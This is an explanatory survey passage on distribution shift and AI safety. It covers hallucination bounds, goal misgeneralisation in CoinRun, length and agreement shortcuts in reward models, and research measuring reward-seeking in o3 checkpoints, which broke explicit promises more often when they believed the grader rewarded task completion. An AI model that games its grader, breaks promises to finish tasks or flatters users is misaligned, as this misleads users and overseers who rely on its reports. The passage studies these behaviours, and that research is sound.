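Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs raises mostly false alarms if such inputs are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Among 100,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are correct. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct when 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.1%. An engineer should therefore estimate how common unfamiliar inputs are before deciding what an alarm should trigger.

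### Estimating accuracy without labels

An engineer may want to estimate a model's accuracy on an entire new dataset that nobody has labelled. One method is average thresholded confidence. If the model is right on 90% of a labelled validation set, the threshold is the confidence level that 90% of validation examples exceed. If only 72% of the new inputs exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 72%. Other methods check how often separately trained models agree, or whether a prediction stays the same after small changes to the image.

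*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. It measured how well each method ranked models by true accuracy, using rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking and $-1$ a reversed one. The table shows the four best methods overall. The last, thresholded optimal transport, compares the model's predicted classes on the new data with the true class frequencies in the validation set.

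| New data | Thresholded confidence | Stability under image changes | Agreement between models | Thresholded optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PACS, new image style | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Tumour slides, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
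| CheXpert, worst group | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

The methods worked well on artificial corruptions, which earlier papers had mostly used to test them, but failed on minority groups. Yu and colleagues suggest they failed because the models were overconfident. A model that has learned to link blond hair with women confidently labels blond men as dark-haired, so its confidence doesn't reveal the error.

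The strongly negative figures in the last column probably also arise because each worst group contains only one class. About 15% of the people in CelebA's training set are blond, so if the validation set is similar, a model that recognises every blond man predicts a class distribution 85 percentage points away from the validation set's. A model that misses all of them is only 15 points away, so it looks better. This failure to handle label shift would occur even without a spurious feature.

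However, single-class test sets do not explain the other failures. When Yu and colleagues tested each PACS class separately, five methods that do not need a mixture of classes, including the first three in the table, still had an average rank correlation of at least 0.64. These methods are therefore useful for comparing models on blurred or noisy images, but an engineer who suspects a spurious feature needs some labelled examples from the affected group.

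A model's internal computation can provide evidence about whether its answer to an unfamiliar prompt is right that its confidence does not. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied tasks in which researchers had already located the internal values that a language model uses to find the answer. In one task, the model says whether a price lies between two limits, and the unfamiliar prompts use a lira sign instead of a dollar sign. To check an answer, they copied those values from the unfamiliar prompt into the model's processing of familiar prompts. If the model still gave the same answer, they took this as a sign that it had used its usual method and that the answer was probably right.

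Across five tasks, this check improved the average score for separating correct from incorrect answers by 13.84% over earlier methods, which used confidence or other internal signals. The check requires labelled familiar examples and a known mechanism, so it is not yet practical for most questions people ask a language model.

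## The same biases in what language models and agents learn to do

A language model writes text and a game-playing agent takes actions, so their mistakes are false statements and unwanted behaviour instead of wrong classes. Some of these mistakes resemble a classifier's errors on rare classes and minority groups. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have mostly discussed the connection between distribution shift and AI safety as an informal analogy. The evidence is now stronger in places, with a proof for rare facts and controlled experiments on the goals of game-playing agents. For language models that work towards a high score, experiments show the behaviour, but much of the explanation is still an analogy.

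### Facts that appear once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess it.

The paper ties the rate of such errors to the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$. If 100 statements about birthdays include ten about each of eight famous people and one about each of 20 other people, the singleton rate is 20/100, or 20%, even though 20 of the 28 people appear only once.

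The model can memorise these 20 people's birthdays, so it may still get them right. Their number matters because it indicates how many people are missing from the data. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next statement from the same source is about someone new roughly equals the share of statements whose subject has appeared only once. About 20% of future questions would therefore be about people the model has never seen.

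Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 99%, any training algorithm produces a model whose error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

Here $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$ (364 for a birthday), and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and $\delta=0$, the error rate is at least 18.0%. The theorem also gives a calibrated algorithm with an error rate of at most 20.1% in this case, so the bound is nearly tight. With only 100,000 examples, the third term alone is 33 percentage points, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

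The proof turns the language model into a classifier. The classifier judges an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, and accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a small threshold. Apart from small corrections and $\delta$, the model's error rate when it writes is at least twice the classifier's error rate. If the classifier rejects the true birthdays of all unseen people, it is wrong on 20% of the true statements, which are 10% of the mix. Doubling this gives a lower bound of 20% on the model's error rate, apart from the same corrections and $\delta$.

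The model gives some answers a probability above the threshold, and $\delta$ is the difference between their total probability under the model and in the training distribution. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but if the training text always gives a date, its $\delta$ is 1. Cross-entropy training pushes $\delta$ towards zero, for the same reason that the ideal classifier gave the blurry shirt probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A model trained only to imitate text will therefore guess, even if the text contains no false statements.

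This cause lies in the data, so no optimiser or model size can supply a birthday that the data omit. Slow learning of rare words can add errors on facts that do appear in the data, and a better optimiser can reduce those. Birthdays differ from Feldman's rare subpopulations because memorising one person's birthday doesn't help a model predict anyone else's, while memorising one example from a rare subpopulation helps with later examples of the same kind.

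The theorem assumes that each correct answer is random, independent of the others and can be written in only one way, and that users ask about the same people as often as the training data do. Few real facts are this arbitrary. *Innovation* (2026) describes a weaker assumption for an earlier version of the bound, under which some unseen statements can be more likely to be true than others, by up to a fixed factor. That earlier version comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which notes that the argument does not explain invented references. An article's title usually appears in many places, so few titles are singletons.

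*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested how error rates depend on singletons and calibration. The relation's strength varied so much with model type, capacity and data that the paper draws only qualitative conclusions. The theorem proves a link between rare facts and errors under its assumptions, but a singleton rate of 20% does not mean that a particular product will have a 20% error rate.

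Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this, since nine of the ten benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right then has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. They propose subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above $t$. With $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and the expected score for answering is $+0.2$ at 80% confidence and $-0.2$ at 70%. They base this argument on incentives and do not measure how much benchmark scoring changes what models learn.

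### An agent that learned to go right

In reinforcement learning, a model takes actions and the algorithm strengthens those that lead to reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known example of a shortcut in this setting. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was the only source of reward and was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

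Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. "Goal" here describes behaviour, so an agent has a goal if the pursuit of some reward explains its actions better than an unoptimised policy would.

How often an agent collects the coin is a misleading measure, because the agent can run into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels where the coin was not at the end, while a policy that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.5%.

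A little variety in the training levels was enough to change the learned goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably, and more random levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level also found coins elsewhere.

The 2% figure does not apply to other tasks. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region around that corner where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using the location as a shortcut until the region was quite large. In another maze, an agent they had trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Nothing in the training levels indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the preference for colour must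 have come from the network or the algorithm.

In another game, an agent learned the wrong goal because keys were scarce in training. It earned rewards only for opening chests, but each chest needed a key, and there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

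The coin experiments changed only the levels, so the data determined which goal the agent learned. The levels with a randomly placed coin had the same role as the minority examples that removed the spurious weight in the earlier linear model. Gradient starvation might explain why the agent ignored the coin, since running right already earned the full reward, but the experiments do not test this.

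*CoinRun* also describes a remedy that doesn't require more levels with rewards. It uses levels in which the coin is away from the right-hand end, but gives the agent no reward in them. Its agent got the coin in 71.7% of test levels, well above the simple policy's 55.5% but still far from reliable.

### Length and agreement in reward models

Developers of language models often cannot write down a rule for what makes a good answer, so they record which of two answers people prefer and train a reward model to predict those choices. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the preferred answers also tend to be longer, or to agree with the user, the reward model can learn to score length or agreement instead of quality.

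A formula from Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, shows how large this effect could be. If a shortcut $s$ and the relevant content are independent given the label $y$, the ideal predictor on the training data has log-odds of

$$\text{logit}\,f^*(x) + \log\frac{P(s\mid y=1)}{P(s\mid y=0)}$$

where $f^*(x)$ is the probability of $y=1$ given the content alone. Suppose the preferred answer is the longer one in 65% of training pairs. Being longer then adds $\log(0.65/0.35)=0.62$ to an answer's log-odds. If the content alone gives the shorter answer a 60% chance of being the better one, the longer answer still comes out ahead, at 55%.

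As with class frequencies, this predictor is the best one for the data it was trained on. But when a language model trains to maximize its score, writing longer answers raises the score without improving the content. Length then no longer indicates quality in the model's answers, so the training itself causes a distribution shift. Collecting pairs in which length and preference are unrelated would help if the correlation is incidental, but not if the people who compare the answers mistake length for quality, because their labels would then be biased.

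These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not measurements of any actual reward model. A 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues gives more direct evidence that language models agree too readily. In it, models abandoned correct answers when users objected. Matton and colleagues, who cite the study, interpret this as a shortcut that lowers training loss, but the behaviour alone does not show whether the models learned it from the reward model or at an earlier stage of training.

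Matton and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no retraining. A second model rewrites each text with every possible value of the shortcut, for example with male and then female names and pronouns in a biography, and the method takes a weighted average of the classifier's predictions. If the weights are fixed, this average ranks texts in the same order as the best predictor that ignores the shortcut, under the paper's assumptions. On two text classification tasks and six language models, a version that sets its own weights often performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on balanced data.

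Applying it to reward models would be an extrapolation. To counter the agreement shortcut, an editor could change the opinion a user expresses and leave the facts alone. Length is harder to address, because lengthening an answer usually changes its content.

### Models that follow their grader

A model can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do it, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward through actions its designers did not intend. A boat in a racing game that drives in circles to collect points is reward hacking, even though it has no concept of a grader. A model that decides not to cheat on a test because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

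That second example shows why reward-seeking is hard to detect. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one do the same things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what the model takes to be true about its grader:

1. Make two copies of a model.
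2. Fine-tune one copy on synthetic documents which imply that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Fine-tune the other on documents that imply the reverse.
3. Give both copies a coding task that they can finish only by breaking an explicit promise, and compare how often they break it.

They put the information into training documents because a model that reads it in a prompt may disbelieve it or recognise that it is being tested. They applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

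| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The grader also gained influence over harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Højmark and colleagues separately tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

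The method measures relative influence, because the documents always give the grader and the other party opposite preferences. A difference of zero would mean that both influence the model equally, and a growing difference could mean that the other party's influence has shrunk. Højmark and colleagues found little change when they compared users with OpenAI's leadership, and from this they conclude that the grader's influence grew. But that comparison would also show little change if users and leadership had lost influence at the same rate.

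The result may not hold for all reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. An increase in reward-seeking during training has therefore been shown for one o3 run, and it is not yet clear which features of that run caused it.

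### Why varied training can favour reward-seeking

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose Trait Selection Decomposition as a way to study such causes. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Variety in the training environments may be one such pressure, since a toy model, *Physics of RL*, predicts that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

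A simplified calculation shows why. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a strategy only when the model tries it. Suppose a model starts out trying a successful strategy with a small probability $p$. Under a standard update rule, the number of steps until the strategy becomes common is roughly proportional to $1/p$. With $M$ environments in equal shares, a trick that works in only one of them gets one step in $M$, so it needs about $M/p$ steps. Reward-seeking can work in all of them, so if it starts with probability $q$, it needs about $1/q$ steps. It becomes common first if

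$$M > \frac{p}{q}$$

If the local tricks start at 1% and reward-seeking at 0.001%, $p/q$ is 1,000. With 100 environments, the local tricks take about 10,000 steps to learn and reward-seeking takes 100,000, so the tricks are learned first. With 10,000 environments, the tricks take a million steps each, while reward-seeking still takes only 100,000. If reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, ten times as many environments are needed to favour it. The boundary between the two outcomes is therefore a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, and *Physics of RL* reports a nearly straight one.

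The calculation assumes that reward-seeking works equally well in every environment and that the local tricks do not transfer at all. Useful general skills, such as careful reading or arithmetic, also transfer and gain the same advantage, so variety favours general strategies over narrow ones but does not determine which general strategy the model learns. The o3 experiment does not test the prediction, because it follows a single run rather than comparing runs with different numbers of environments.

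Diversifying the training data worked in CoinRun because going right failed in some levels and earned no reward there. Doing whatever the grader rewards has no such exceptions in training, as long as the model correctly predicts what the grader will reward. It resembles a spurious feature that agrees with the label in every example of every environment, which invariant risk minimisation would also accept as reliable. Højmark and colleagues therefore conclude that training on more varied data, the usual advice, may not remove reward-seeking.

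The comparison with spurious features is an analogy, but it can guide training and testing. Training in more environments can still remove shortcuts that fail in some of them, such as relying on a fixed location. But a high score in more environments doesn't show whether a model follows its grader or the intended goal. To find out, developers need tests in which the two conflict.

### Repeating what a model learns late

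Language models also tend to learn simple things first. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 small tasks during the pretraining of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. They learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late. The order was no longer consistent when the researchers instead set the threshold at a given fraction of each model's own best score.

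Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, try to even out this order by changing the data. They start from sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that computes each gradient at a slightly worse point nearby and so favours flat minima. For a simplified transformer, they prove that it spreads early learning time more evenly over easy and hard features than gradient descent does. But in their test on a language model, a version of it took more than six times as long as AdamW. Their cheaper substitute keeps the ordinary optimiser and repeats the examples that a model learns late:

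1. Train a small language model, with 70 million parameters, on a third of one pass through the data.
2. Record the loss on every example at five points and split the examples into two clusters by how their losses develop.
3. Add copies of the examples in the high-loss cluster, then fine-tune the larger model on the result.

In a collection of 262,000 mathematics problems, this marked about 38% of the examples as hard. Including each of these twice raises their share of the dataset to 55%. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks after fine-tuning with AdamW.

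| Model | No copies | Random copies | Copies of easy examples | Copies of hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5 | 54.2 | 53.0 | 55.7 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 28.2 | 28.3 | 26.6 | 30.0 |
| Gemma3-1B | 17.3 | not reported | not reported | 20.5 |
| Phi-2 | 56.5 | not reported | not reported | 58.0 |

With Muon, copying hard examples raised Phi-2's accuracy from 57.2% to 58.0%. Copying random examples made almost no difference, so the gains do not come from longer training. The 58.0% appears to come from a run in which Phi-2 itself identified the hard examples, because another comparison gives 57.3% when the small model does so. The paper's headline gain of up to 18% is relative and refers to Gemma, whose accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points. The other gains are below 2 points, and scores on some benchmarks fell.

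Gangavarapu and colleagues also had a language model write new problems based on the hard examples. These helped less than copies of the hard examples, perhaps because only about half of the new problems were hard. Using both worked best.

Experiments show the gains in accuracy for small models and mathematics. It is less certain that the gains come from a weaker simplicity bias, because the benchmarks do not measure which features a model uses. The method also selects examples by their loss, so it can repeat wrong solutions as well as difficult ones.

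Repetition cannot fix the errors on rare facts either. Copying every birthday that appears once would reduce the singleton rate to zero, but the bound would no longer apply, because it assumes that the examples are independent draws from the source. The copies would help a model remember those birthdays but add no information about people missing from the data.
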